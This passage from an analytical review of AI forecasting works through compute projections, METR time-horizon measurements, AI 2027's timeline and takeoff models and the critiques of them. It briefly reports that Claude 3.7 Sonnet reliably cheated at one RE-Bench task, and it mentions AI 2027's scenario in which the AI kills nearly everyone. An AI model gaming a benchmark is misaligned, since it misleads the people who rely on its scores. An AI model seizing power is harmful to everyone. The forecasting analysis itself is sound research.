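Epoch AI's figures also show that the method must fail after the late 2020s, when a forecast of compute will need a forecast of GDP. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world triples its own, they will have about 80 per cent within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. For them to keep quadrupling it, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI every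 year, starting from perhaps a trillion dollars in 2027. Epoch AI concludes that this is possible only if AI greatly speeds up the whole economy.

### The same forecast in a European story

*Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's place in the AI economy, uses the AI Futures Project's compute projections but not its story. According to the scenario, the compute forecast "does not presuppose" the project's other predictions about AI progress. This agrees with Dean's grading of his production estimates.

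The project forecast 435 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030. *Europe 2031* lowers this to about 370 gigawatts by 2031 because of an expected shortage of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. In its forecast, annual growth slows from about 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold by 2031. *Europe 2031* also checks its total against the machines' capacity. About 700 machines could in theory produce 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI compute between 2026 and 2031, so half of that capacity would be enough.

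The main story and the epilogue both use this total. In the main story, Europe has slightly over 5 per cent of the world's compute in 2031, or about 20 gigawatts. In the epilogue, an ambitious policy raises its share to 15 per cent, or about 55 gigawatts. The world total stays the same because factories are already producing almost as many chips as they can, and most of Europe's gain comes out of the American share. Kahn and Wiener's eight futures also shared one set of growth figures, but here the shared total has a physical explanation, and Europe's share changes between the two plots.

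*Europe 2031* counts compute in gigawatts, which are more useful to people planning power grids. The choice of unit makes a large difference to China's share of the world's AI compute, which is about 11.5 per cent in gigawatts but only about 5 per cent in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. *AI 2027* gives China 12 per cent in H100-equivalents. Some of the difference between the two H100-equivalent figures may be chips that Chinese companies use abroad or have smuggled in, which Dean tried to include. If the lower figure is right, DeepCent would be much further behind OpenBrain than it is in the story, where the race between them drives the plot.

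### A model in which output feeds back into AI

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, calculates compute and GDP together. Its name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, where "endogenous" means that the model calculates a quantity instead of taking it from the user.

Each round of the calculation begins with investment in chips and research, which raises *effective compute*, a measure that combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of software. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy and supplies more digital workers for the tasks it can already do. Output rises, and part of the extra output goes into more chips and research, which starts the next round. Frictions slow this loop. Building capital quickly costs more than building it slowly, energy and hardware have physical limits, and users can add a resource, such as land,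 that investment cannot increase.

Automation's effect on output depends heavily on whether the workers it replaces move to other tasks. In a much simplified model, every product needs a fixed amount of each task, and compute and machinery are plentiful. If AI takes over half of the tasks and the displaced workers move to the other half, each remaining task has twice as many people and output can double. If AI takes over 90 per cent of the tasks and the workers again move to the rest, output can rise tenfold. But if the displaced workers leave the labour force, the remaining tasks have no more people than before and output does not rise. Epoch AI's *GATE* includes both extremes and leaves the cases between them for later work.

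This example also illustrates the main economic argument against explosive growth. When tasks depend on one another, the ones AI cannot do limit total output, however cheap the automated ones become. The usual reply is that this limit disappears if AI eventually does every task. *GATE* includes these bottlenecks and lets users set how strongly tasks depend on each other and how much effective compute full automation requires.

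A GNP projection like Kahn and Wiener's starts from a chosen growth rate and has no such loop. In *GATE* the growth rate is a result, but the modeller still has to choose other parameters by judgement. One is the effective compute needed to automate all work, which nobody has measured. If the guess is ten times too low, full automation comes a year later than the model shows if effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Aschenbrenner assumed, and about two years later if it grows threefold a year.

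Epoch AI also lists economic reasons why the model might mislead. The model assumes that a single planner makes all investment decisions to maximise people's consumption over time. Real companies ignore benefits that go to others, so they may underinvest in research, and investors who are unsure whether AI will work may also hold back. Users can switch on additions to the model that account for both problems. The model also leaves out shortages of training data, new kinds of work that appear as old ones disappear, people's wish for more leisure, and productivity growth from anything other than AI. Most of these factors would slow AI's effect on the economy, but the last would raise output.

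### A million robots a month

*AI 2027* contains almost no GDP figures. It describes GDP growth in 2028 as "stratospheric" and adds in a note that growth accelerates by about 1.5 orders of magnitude. If the world economy now doubles every twenty years, it would double in seven or eight months at that rate. Output matters to the plot because the AI systems need people to run factories and power stations until robots can do it. In the story, the United States and China set up special economic zones, convert existing factories as governments did in the Second World War, and make a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

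The support for this speed is a set of comparisons. A car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, so perhaps a robotic economy could copy itself in about that time. Plants and insects reproduce in weeks, and bacteria in hours. These comparisons make fast growth imaginable, but the figure of a million robots a month is not calculated from them. The car comparison also makes self-copying look easier than it is, because a car factory doesn't make the presses, steel mills and chip plants it depends on.

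*The industrial explosion*, an essay that covers the subject at greater length, proposes a similar sequence in which AI systems first direct human workers, raising physical output tenfold within a few years, and robot factories then double about once a year. It expects costs to fall along the way, citing hardware industries, where the cost of a product has halved with every 1 to 2.5 doublings of production. One commenter took the essay to imply growth perhaps two to four times slower than in *AI 2027*.

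The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026). They assume output would be about 200,000 a year at the end of 2027. If demand jumped then, they consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible. *AI 2027* has robot production reaching a million a month, or 12 million a year, two years earlier. If all of those robots were humanoids, production would have to grow sixty-fold during 2028. The fastest growth in the wartime cases that Denain and Rivière examined was less than fivefold a year, for American synthetic rubber.

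The forecast is much more modest relative to current production if other machines count. Manufacturers already make about 33 million wheeled robots a year, most of them vacuum cleaners, along with 16 million drones and 570,000 industrial arms. *AI 2027* mentions "a variety of robots" but does not give a number for each type. Making a million simple machines a month would be unremarkable, but they could not replace people in building and running factories.

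Some parts would be hard to supply. Each humanoid in Denain and Rivière's design needs six planetary reducers, gearboxes that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Twelve million humanoids would need 72 million reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though American companies can convert a car plant in six to ten months. The conversions would therefore have to begin very early in 2028. Money is a smaller obstacle. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reports that Tesla is aiming for a price of about 20,000 dollars, at which 12 million robots would cost 240 billion dollars, about a quarter of the world's yearly investment in AI.

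Denain and Rivière assumed that ordinary engineers and managers would direct the work, and they mostly left out robots that build more robots. A defender of *AI 2027* can fairly answer that superintelligent AI systems manage its factories. These systems design the robots and production lines, instruct every worker through a headset, and operate in zones where governments have waived the usual rules. AI Frontiers adds that factories need human dexterity today largely because people designed them for human hands, and that machines could do the same work with tools fixed to their arms. Better management would help most with planning mistakes, permits and poor designs, and less with the time needed to make and install precision equipment. Nobody has evidence on how much a superintelligence could shorten that time.

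The sceptics described in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* expect two bottlenecks to stretch the transition over decades. Shortages of compute would slow AI research, and slow construction and regulation would delay AI's effects on the rest of the economy. *AI 2027* answers the first mainly with faster software progress and the second with wartime mobilisation. In a discussion published as Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, one participant estimated that going from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or more cheap, repairable robots would take ten to twenty years. He pointed to Waymo, whose self-driving cars basically work but will still need years to replace most taxis. Waymo's pace is probably too slow a guide to the *AI 2027* scenario, because the company has never had the backing of a government at war.

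The robot economy's doubling time directly affects the ending of *AI 2027*. If the robot economy is 5 per cent as large as the human one at the end of 2028 and doubles every year, it catches up in the spring of 2033. In the scenario, it has filled the special zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030, and the AI kills nearly everyone that summer. To catch up by then, the robot economy would have to double about every four months.

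## Timeline models: from a trend in task length to a date

A forecast of computing power shows how many chips a company could own in 2027, but not whether its AI systems will be able to do research by then. In *AI 2027*, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and nearly everything afterwards depends on that date. The forecasters estimated it by extrapolating the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems.

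### What a time horizon measures

METR first times people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience and asks them to finish each task as quickly as possible. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which a few very slow attempts distort less than they would an ordinary average. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is

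$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}}.$$

Here $p(t)$ is the system's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $k$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the *50% time horizon*. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the chance is 80%, and in METR's early data it was about a fifth of the 50% horizon. With that ratio, a system with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, and it completes about one in five tasks that take a person five hours.

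A system with a 50% horizon of two hours can consistently succeed at some two-hour tasks and consistently fail at others. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon also measures how difficult tasks are, not how long a system works on them. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. The people whose work set the times had never seen the code, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee, not by someone who knows the project.

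Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. None of the tasks involves working with others, very few penalize mistakes, and he considers the sample of human testers small and biased. Some of this would affect only the level of the trend. If real work were always four times as hard as METR's tasks, the doubling time would be the same and every date would be two doubling times later. A growing gap between real work and the benchmark would be a bigger problem.

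### Where the measurements stood in 2026

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) added that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024. METR switched to a larger set of tasks in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error (METR 2026).

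The leading systems then became too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. To find the task length at which a system fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the system fails, and the longest in the original set took people about 16 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little data for setting an upper limit. The estimate was twice that of the previous leader, released two months earlier, but Lee points out that nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical accident. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

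In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, for which METR estimated how long a person would take, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that systems such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

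Progress was weaker on tasks that require judgement. METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The systems also scored philosophical arguments worse than people did. Both results matter to forecasts of automated research because researchers have to decide what is worth testing before anyone can check an answer.

### Two curves from one starting point

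The first method in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, a Harvard forecaster then working part-time at METR, had to choose how fast the horizon would double and how long it would have to become.

The forecasters chose a doubling time of 4.5 months as a compromise between three estimates, giving some weight to each. METR's data gave 7 months for 2019 to 2025 but only 3.5 months for the period from 2024, and another coding benchmark gave 2.5 months.

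They disagreed much more about the threshold for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of work. He noted that METR's human testers had a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so AI might outperform people long before it could do year-long projects. Lifland thought an AI would need to complete real projects that take the best engineers six months. He raised this to ten years on METR's tasks, because those tasks are tidier than real work and the people timed on them were less expert and less familiar with the code. In one comparison, METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew METR's code to fix problems in it.

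If the doubling time stays at 4.5 months, the horizon after $t$ months is

$$H(t)=15\text{ minutes}\times 2^{t/4.5}.$$

This is the exponential curve. For the superexponential one, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6. The time needed for $n$ doublings is a geometric series:

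$$t_n=4.5\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots+0.9^{\,n-1})=4.5\times\frac{1-0.9^n}{1-0.9}=45\,(1-0.9^n).$$

As $n$ grows, $0.9^n$ shrinks towards zero, so even infinitely many doublings take only 45 months. Solving for $n$ and putting the result into $H=15\times 2^n$ gives

$$H(t)=15\text{ minutes}\times\left(1-\frac{t}{45}\right)^{-6.58},$$

where the exponent is $\ln 2/\ln 0.9$. At 45 months the bracket reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite.

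The table applies these formulas to the forecasters' central values, using a 2,000-hour working year and counting from March 2025. The dates do not include any speed-up from AI-assisted research and do not come from the published simulation.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Exponential curve | Superexponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months, December 2028 | 29 months, August 2027 |
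| 10 years of work (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months, April 2031 | 37 months, April 2028 |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 months, December 2028 |

The two thresholds differ by a factor of 80, which puts Lifland's date more than two years after Jurkovic's on the exponential curve but less than eight months after it on the superexponential curve. Lifland's allowance for the tidiness of METR's tasks raises the requirement from six months to ten years. That adds about 19 months on the exponential curve and fewer than five on the superexponential one. The threshold is the hardest number to justify, and it affects the date much less when a forecaster chooses the superexponential curve.

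Lifland's allowance is also a fixed multiple, so it fails if AI's performance on real work falls further behind its performance on the benchmark. Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) that this was happening, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80 per cent success, the horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would suggest. These OpenAI data cover only four months at one company, but they measure the work that the forecast is about.

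On METR's own tasks, the reported figures are close to the forecast. For September 2026, around the time OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the exponential curve gives 4 hours and the superexponential curve about 7. If Astra's working week (40 hours) is a 50% horizon and its 80% horizon is still a fifth of that, its 80% horizon is 8 hours. That is closer to the superexponential curve, but the Astra figure comes from a different set of tasks. The result would also be closer to the exponential curve if the 50% horizon were somewhat more than five times the 80% horizon.

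Lifland gave the exponential and superexponential trends a probability of 45 per cent each, while Jurkovic gave the exponential 50 per cent and the superexponential 40. Both gave the remaining 10 per cent to a slowing trend in which each doubling takes 10 per cent longer than the last.

### Adding the help of AI

Lifland and Jurkovic adjusted the horizon date to get a date for a superhuman coder. The definition requires that a company can use 5 per cent of its compute to run 30 times as many AI coders as it has human research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. They added four months for reaching that cost and speed, and subtracted 1.2 months because companies' internal systems are better than the public ones METR tests.

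The largest adjustment is for AI systems that speed up AI research before they can automate it. The forecasters used an *AI R&D progress multiplier*, the number of times faster AI software improves with AI help than with human researchers alone. Lifland put it at about 1.1 in early 2025 and 8.5 once a superhuman coder exists. In the published simulation, the multiplier between those points is

$$m(x)=1.1\left(\frac{8.5}{1.1}\right)^{x},$$

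where $x$ is the fraction of the required progress already made. The forecasters attributed half of AI progress to software and half to compute, and only the software half speeds up. The overall pace is therefore $(m+1)/2$.

On Lifland's exponential path, the superhuman coder needs 77 months of progress at the 2024 pace, including four for cost and speed. On his superexponential path, it needs 41. The growing multiplier for AI's help cuts these times roughly in half, to about 40 and 21 calendar months. After the subtraction for internal systems, the dates are mid-2028 and late 2026. AI Futures Project later gave September 2028 and January 2027 for the same central values, within about three months of this hand calculation.

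The simulation repeats this with thousands of random draws. The initial median was 2027 for both forecasters, with an 80 per cent range of 2025 to 2039 for Lifland and 2025 to 2033 for Jurkovic.

### Benchmark saturation plus gaps

Lifland trusted a second method more, because it has a separate estimate for each difference between a benchmark and real research instead of combining them all in one threshold. The method starts with RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, in which people and AI systems try to improve a score. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The best AI result in early 2025 was about 0.6, taking the best of several attempts. The forecasters left out two of the seven tasks, one because a system could do well by luck and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated at it.

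The forecasters defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could average. A logistic curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026. The early part of a logistic curve doesn't show where it will flatten, as with Kahn's population plateau, so the forecasters assumed a ceiling of about 2.0. The simulation drew its saturation dates from ranges the forecasters chose by judgement, not from this curve.

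The method then adds the time needed to cross a series of gaps. The table gives the forecasters' medians in months of progress at the 2024 pace. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied two of its professional forecasters for these estimates.

| Gap after saturation | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks, up to about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
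| Working without supplied feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The columns add up to about 42, 33 and 75 months. The median total is somewhat higher than these sums, because each estimate has a long tail of large values. AI-assisted research then shortens the time needed, as in the first method. The initial median dates for the superhuman coder were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

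The estimates of the feedback gap show how forecasters arrive at such numbers. RE-Bench lets a system check its score at any time, but most research offers no such score. Jurkovic guessed that choosing the best of several scored attempts was worth four to eight months of progress and made up about a third of the gap, which suggested a total of 12 to 24 months. He then reduced this to three months, assuming that systems able to handle huge projects would already have crossed half the gap and allowing for training on checkable tasks to carry over to vaguer ones. FutureSearch estimated 18 months, pointing out that AI agents had consulted the scoring function 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. METR's November 2026 results on judgement make three months look optimistic but don't establish the right figure.

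### titotal's objections and the replies

The most detailed criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist under the pseudonym titotal. It covers many errors of detail but mainly criticizes the shape of the superexponential curve, the curve's fit to past data and the formula for AI-assisted research.

Because each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, the superexponential curve becomes infinite after 45 months, which is the first doubling time of 4.5 months divided by 0.1. The starting horizon and the threshold do not affect this result. Suppose AI systems in March 2025 could manage only tasks of 15 nanoseconds. They would need another 36 doublings to reach Lifland's threshold, which would take about 13 more years on the exponential curve but eight more months on the superexponential curve.

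AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon must also lengthen the first doubling time. The forecasters think doublings become easier because systems are more capable, not because time has passed. A system 36 doublings behind would therefore be on a much earlier part of the same curve, where a single doubling takes about 16 years. This answers the nanosecond example, but the date when the horizon becomes infinite still depends on one number that the forecasters estimated from a short stretch of data and another that they chose by judgement.

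The authors' main argument for superexponential growth is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because no task would be long enough to bring its success rate down to 80 per cent. An exponential curve never becomes infinite, so if such an AI ever exists, growth must at some point have been faster than exponential. METR's original paper makes the same argument. Titotal objected that an infinite horizon would mean completing tasks that take a person infinitely long. The disagreement is partly about definitions. The authors measure tasks by how long people take, so an AI only has to keep beating people. Someone who thinks of the horizon as the number of steps in a task will expect every AI to have a limit.

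Even on the authors' definition, the argument shows only that growth must speed up eventually. The horizon could double at a steady rate until it reached several years and then shoot upwards. The exponential curve would then give the better date for Jurkovic's threshold. The authors argue for an earlier change because, they say, long tasks depend mostly on planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes. These skills carry over from one long project to another, while short tasks each need their own specialised knowledge. Titotal suspected the opposite for current AI systems, because they learn from examples and there are far more examples of week-long jobs than of year-long ones.

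Lifland tested his intuition by estimating how hard different doublings would be before working out what his answers implied for the curve. His answers implied that each doubling needs about 7 per cent less progress than the last from hours to weeks, and about 30 per cent less from weeks to years. By these estimates, the published curve, which uses a constant 10 per cent, speeds up too much at first and too little later. He still concluded that he should have given superexponential growth a probability of more than 45 per cent.

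Past data cannot determine which curve the trend follows. Titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's eleven data points. Both matched the points closely, but by 2030 one became infinite while the other reached a horizon of only a few months. The forecasters agreed that many curves fit, and said they relied much more on their conceptual arguments than on the recent acceleration. They also withdrew their argument that companies were releasing systems sooner after training than they used to, and that correcting for this would make the trend steeper. Titotal had shown that the correction would make the trend less steep, because if earlier systems waited longer for release, the improvements were further apart than the release dates suggest.

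Titotal found the clearest error by running the speed-up formula backwards. Since the multiplier compares progress with AI help to progress without it, it should never fall below one. The published formula put the overall pace of progress in 2022 at about 0.6, as if AI had slowed researchers down. AI Futures Project accepted that this was a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the extra speed, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5, and then add one:

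$$m(x)=1+0.1\left(\frac{7.5}{0.1}\right)^{x}.$$

Halfway to the superhuman coder, the correction lowers the multiplier from 3.06 to 1.87, so the 77 months of progress on Lifland's exponential path take about 50 calendar months instead of 40. In the project's full simulation, the correction moved the median by nine months.

With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve fits METR's past data much better, while the exponential curve fits the earliest points worse. The authors admitted that the good fit was largely luck, since they had not run the model backwards before publishing it. The fit is somewhat more persuasive than if they had tuned the curve to the data, but it still rests on a few noisy points.

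Titotal also objected that the second method replaces today's measured horizon with guesses about the horizon and its doubling time at some later date. The guessed doubling time was about three months, shorter than the current 4.5 months, even in runs that were supposed to keep it constant. AI Futures Project acknowledged problems with how it had joined the pieces. It answered the general complaint that nobody should base life decisions on such a model by saying that people who refuse to model the future still have to guess at it.

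### Coding automation in the AI Futures Model

The first milestone in the December 2025 replacement model is the *automated coder*, an AI that could take over all of a company's coding work. AI Futures Project dropped the requirement that the AI be very fast and cheap, so this milestone comes earlier than a superhuman coder. The model still extrapolates METR's trend to a threshold, but it no longer treats time as the cause of progress.

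Each step of the calculation starts with a company's human researchers, its AI coders and the compute available for experiments. Together these determine how much research gets done, and that research makes the software more efficient. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute, which determines the time horizon. More capable AI then automates more of the coding, which adds to the research done in the next step. The automated coder arrives when the time horizon reaches the threshold.

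With this structure, the trend can bend in either direction. If investors stop paying for more chips or companies run out of researchers to hire, effective compute grows more slowly and so does the horizon. If AI makes researchers more productive, both grow faster. The model keeps the superexponential assumption, but each doubling now needs a smaller increase in effective compute than the last, instead of less time. The central value for this reduction is 8 per cent, with increases measured in orders of magnitude. The horizon can then become infinite after a total increase 12.5 times the one needed for the first doubling. Under the old value of 10 per cent, the multiple was ten.

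Two changes in the new model weaken the effect of AI-assisted research. In the 2025 model, AI that doubled the pace of software research doubled it permanently. The new model includes diminishing returns, so the same help produces less as easy ideas run out. It also treats compute for experiments as a separate input. A company with ten times as many coders but the same number of chips has to queue its experiments, so it cannot do ten times as much research. The new model puts full coding automation several years later than the 2025 model did, mostly because of how it handles automation.

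Kokotajlo remained nervous about relying heavily on METR's trend. He did not know whether automating coding would require an 80% horizon of one month or of a hundred years. The people METR timed on long tasks also tended to be more skilled than those it timed on short ones. Because of how the logistic fit works, a system can improve at some tasks and end up with a shorter measured horizon. He would have preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up real programmers, but nobody had measured that regularly.

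In December 2025 Kokotajlo also leaned towards thinking that the faster doublings since 2024 were temporary. Companies had been rapidly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for successful attempts, and they could not sustain that pace once it took up most of their training compute. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 shows no slowdown on checkable tasks, but it is too early to rule one out.

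### METR's model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa of METR thought it too sensitive to one of them, the rate at which horizon doublings get easier, which could move the automated coder by two decades. In February 2026 he published a model that drops the time horizon altogether. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* has eight parameters and two equations:

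$$\frac{dS}{dt}=\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha}C^{\zeta}S^{1-\beta},\qquad f=\frac{1}{1+\left(E/CS\right)^{v}}.$$

In the first equation, $S$ is software efficiency, $L$ is the number of human researchers, $C$ is compute and $f$ is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. If AI does three quarters of the tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining quarter, with four times as many people on each task. Dividing $L$ by $1-f$ therefore multiplies their effective number by four. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set how much extra labour and compute help, and a higher $\beta$ makes each further improvement harder.

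The second equation uses effective compute, $C$ times $S$, to calculate the fraction of tasks AI can do. That fraction is half when effective compute equals $E$. The parameter $v$ sets how quickly the fraction rises after that, though the fraction never quite reaches 100 per cent.

With Kwa's middle value for $v$, going from 50 to 99 per cent automation takes about 490,000 times as much effective compute. He estimates that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. At that rate, the increase takes a little over five years. Kwa assumed that AI could already do between 25 and 50 per cent of the tasks, and starting from the middle of that range rather than at 50 per cent adds about seven months. This rough calculation gives 99 per cent automation in the autumn of 2031. The median in his simulations is in 2032,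 which he puts in the middle of the year in one passage and late in the year in another. The later date suggests that, in the central case, AI's help with research is slightly outweighed by research getting harder and compute growing more slowly.

AI labour adds only modestly to research output because the exponent on labour is only about 0.2. At 99 per cent automation, a hundred times as many people work on each remaining task, but this raises research output only about 2.6-fold. Kwa also made the model cautious by excluding superexponential growth and by not letting AI make up for slow human tasks by doing more of the automated ones. However, the model favours earlier dates in one respect, because it allows unlimited compute to produce unlimited progress even with a fixed number of researchers.

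Kwa concluded from this and similar models that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. The AI Futures Project's similar date is weaker support for his conclusion than an independent estimate would be, because he started from their model and took most of his parameter values from other timeline models and from asking around. He also saw no practical way to test his model against past data, because AI had automated very little research before 2025.

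Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes later evidence about the speed-up. In an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, METR found that by October 2026 the company was improving its AI on easily measured tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of this speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure.

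Taken at face value, the finding fits Kwa's parameters poorly. If AI labour alone made research 1.8 times as fast, an exponent of 0.2 implies roughly 16 times as much effective labour. In his model, AI would have to do about 94 per cent of research tasks to provide that much. The same calculation for the low end of METR's range gives about 64 per cent, which his model could reach by October 2026 if it started at the top of its January range. If the central estimate is right, either automation at Anthropic had gone much further than Kwa assumed, or extra labour speeds up research more than his model allows.

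## Takeoff models: from automated coding to superintelligence

When AI speeds up AI research, the next system arrives sooner than it otherwise would and can speed up the research further. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that this may not happen, because good ideas may become harder to find. Suppose each generation of AI doubles the speed of research. If the next generation needs three times as much research as the last, it takes one and a half times as long to arrive. If it needs only one and a half times as much, it takes three quarters as long.

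*AI 2027* has an accelerating takeoff, in which superintelligence follows the superhuman coder of March 2027 within the year.

### Three gaps in under a year

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines four milestones. The first is the superhuman coder. The second, the superhuman AI researcher, does the whole job of the company's best researcher, thirty times as fast and in thirty times as many copies. The third, the superintelligent AI researcher, is twice as far above the best researcher, on a logarithmic scale, as the best is above the median. The fourth, artificial superintelligence, exceeds the best professionals by a similar margin at every cognitive task.

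The forecasters estimated how many years people would need to cross each gap between milestones without using the new AI in their research. They then used the AI R&D progress multiplier from the timelines model to estimate how much faster the work would go with that AI. They assumed the company got no additional computing power, so all of the progress comes from better software.

If the multiplier rises geometrically from $a$ to $b$ as the work proceeds, it equals $a(b/a)^x$ when a fraction $x$ of the work is done. A gap of $P$ human-only years then takes

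$$T=\int_0^1\frac{P}{a(b/a)^x}\,dx=\frac{P\,(1/a-1/b)}{\ln(b/a)}$$

calendar years. For the first gap, this is $4\times(0.2-0.04)/1.61$, or 0.40 years.

| Gap | Human-only years (median) | Multiplier | Months by the formula | Simulated median in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
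| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The forecasters write only that they interpolate the multiplier exponentially, which could also mean that it grows exponentially over calendar time. The last two gaps would then take 2.3 and 1.4 months. Their simulated medians fit the formula above much better than this alternative.

The human-only times add up to 118 years. If the multiplier stayed at 5, the takeoff would last almost 24 years. It lasts about ten months instead because the multiplier grows faster than the remaining work does.

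The simulated median for the first gap is shorter than the formula's result because the forecasters gave a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. In those runs the gap is zero, which lowers the median.

The medians for the separate gaps also cannot be added to get the median for the whole takeoff. The three simulated medians come to about nine months, but the median date for superintelligence is April 2028, thirteen months after the start. Each gap has a small chance of lasting decades, and one long gap is enough to make the whole takeoff long. If three independent gaps each had a 20 per cent chance of taking ten years, there would be a 49 per cent chance that at least one did. The gaps in the simulation are correlated, which weakens this effect but does not remove it.

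The 80 per cent range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Even this range leaves out some uncertainty, because the simulation varies the human-only times but holds the multipliers fixed.

### How the forecasters estimated the human-only years

The first gap is between an AI that can write any code and one that can also decide which experiments are worth running. The forecasters gave a 15 per cent chance that there is no gap and divided the rest among three cases. In the first, at 25 per cent, the AI needs only new training exercises, which would take people about two years to build. In the second, at 30 per cent, the training also needs more computing power than the company has, so people must first make the algorithms more efficient. In the third, also at 30 per cent, the AI has a deeper limitation, such as learning too slowly from examples, and removing it is a scientific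 problem. The forecasters guessed about five years for each of the last two cases. They argued that AI researchers had overcome similar barriers in the past decade, so this one should take years but not decades.

For the second gap, they used a formula for diminishing returns. They assumed that the field would have accumulated about ten years' worth of research, measured in years of work at the 2025 pace, when AI matched the company's median researcher. People working alone would then need $h$ more years to reach the superhuman researcher. This multiplies the accumulated research by $1+h/10$. By definition, the next gap is twice as large on a logarithmic scale, so it multiplies the total by the square of that factor. The human-only time is therefore

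$$P=(10+h)\left[\left(1+\frac{h}{10}\right)^2-1\right].$$

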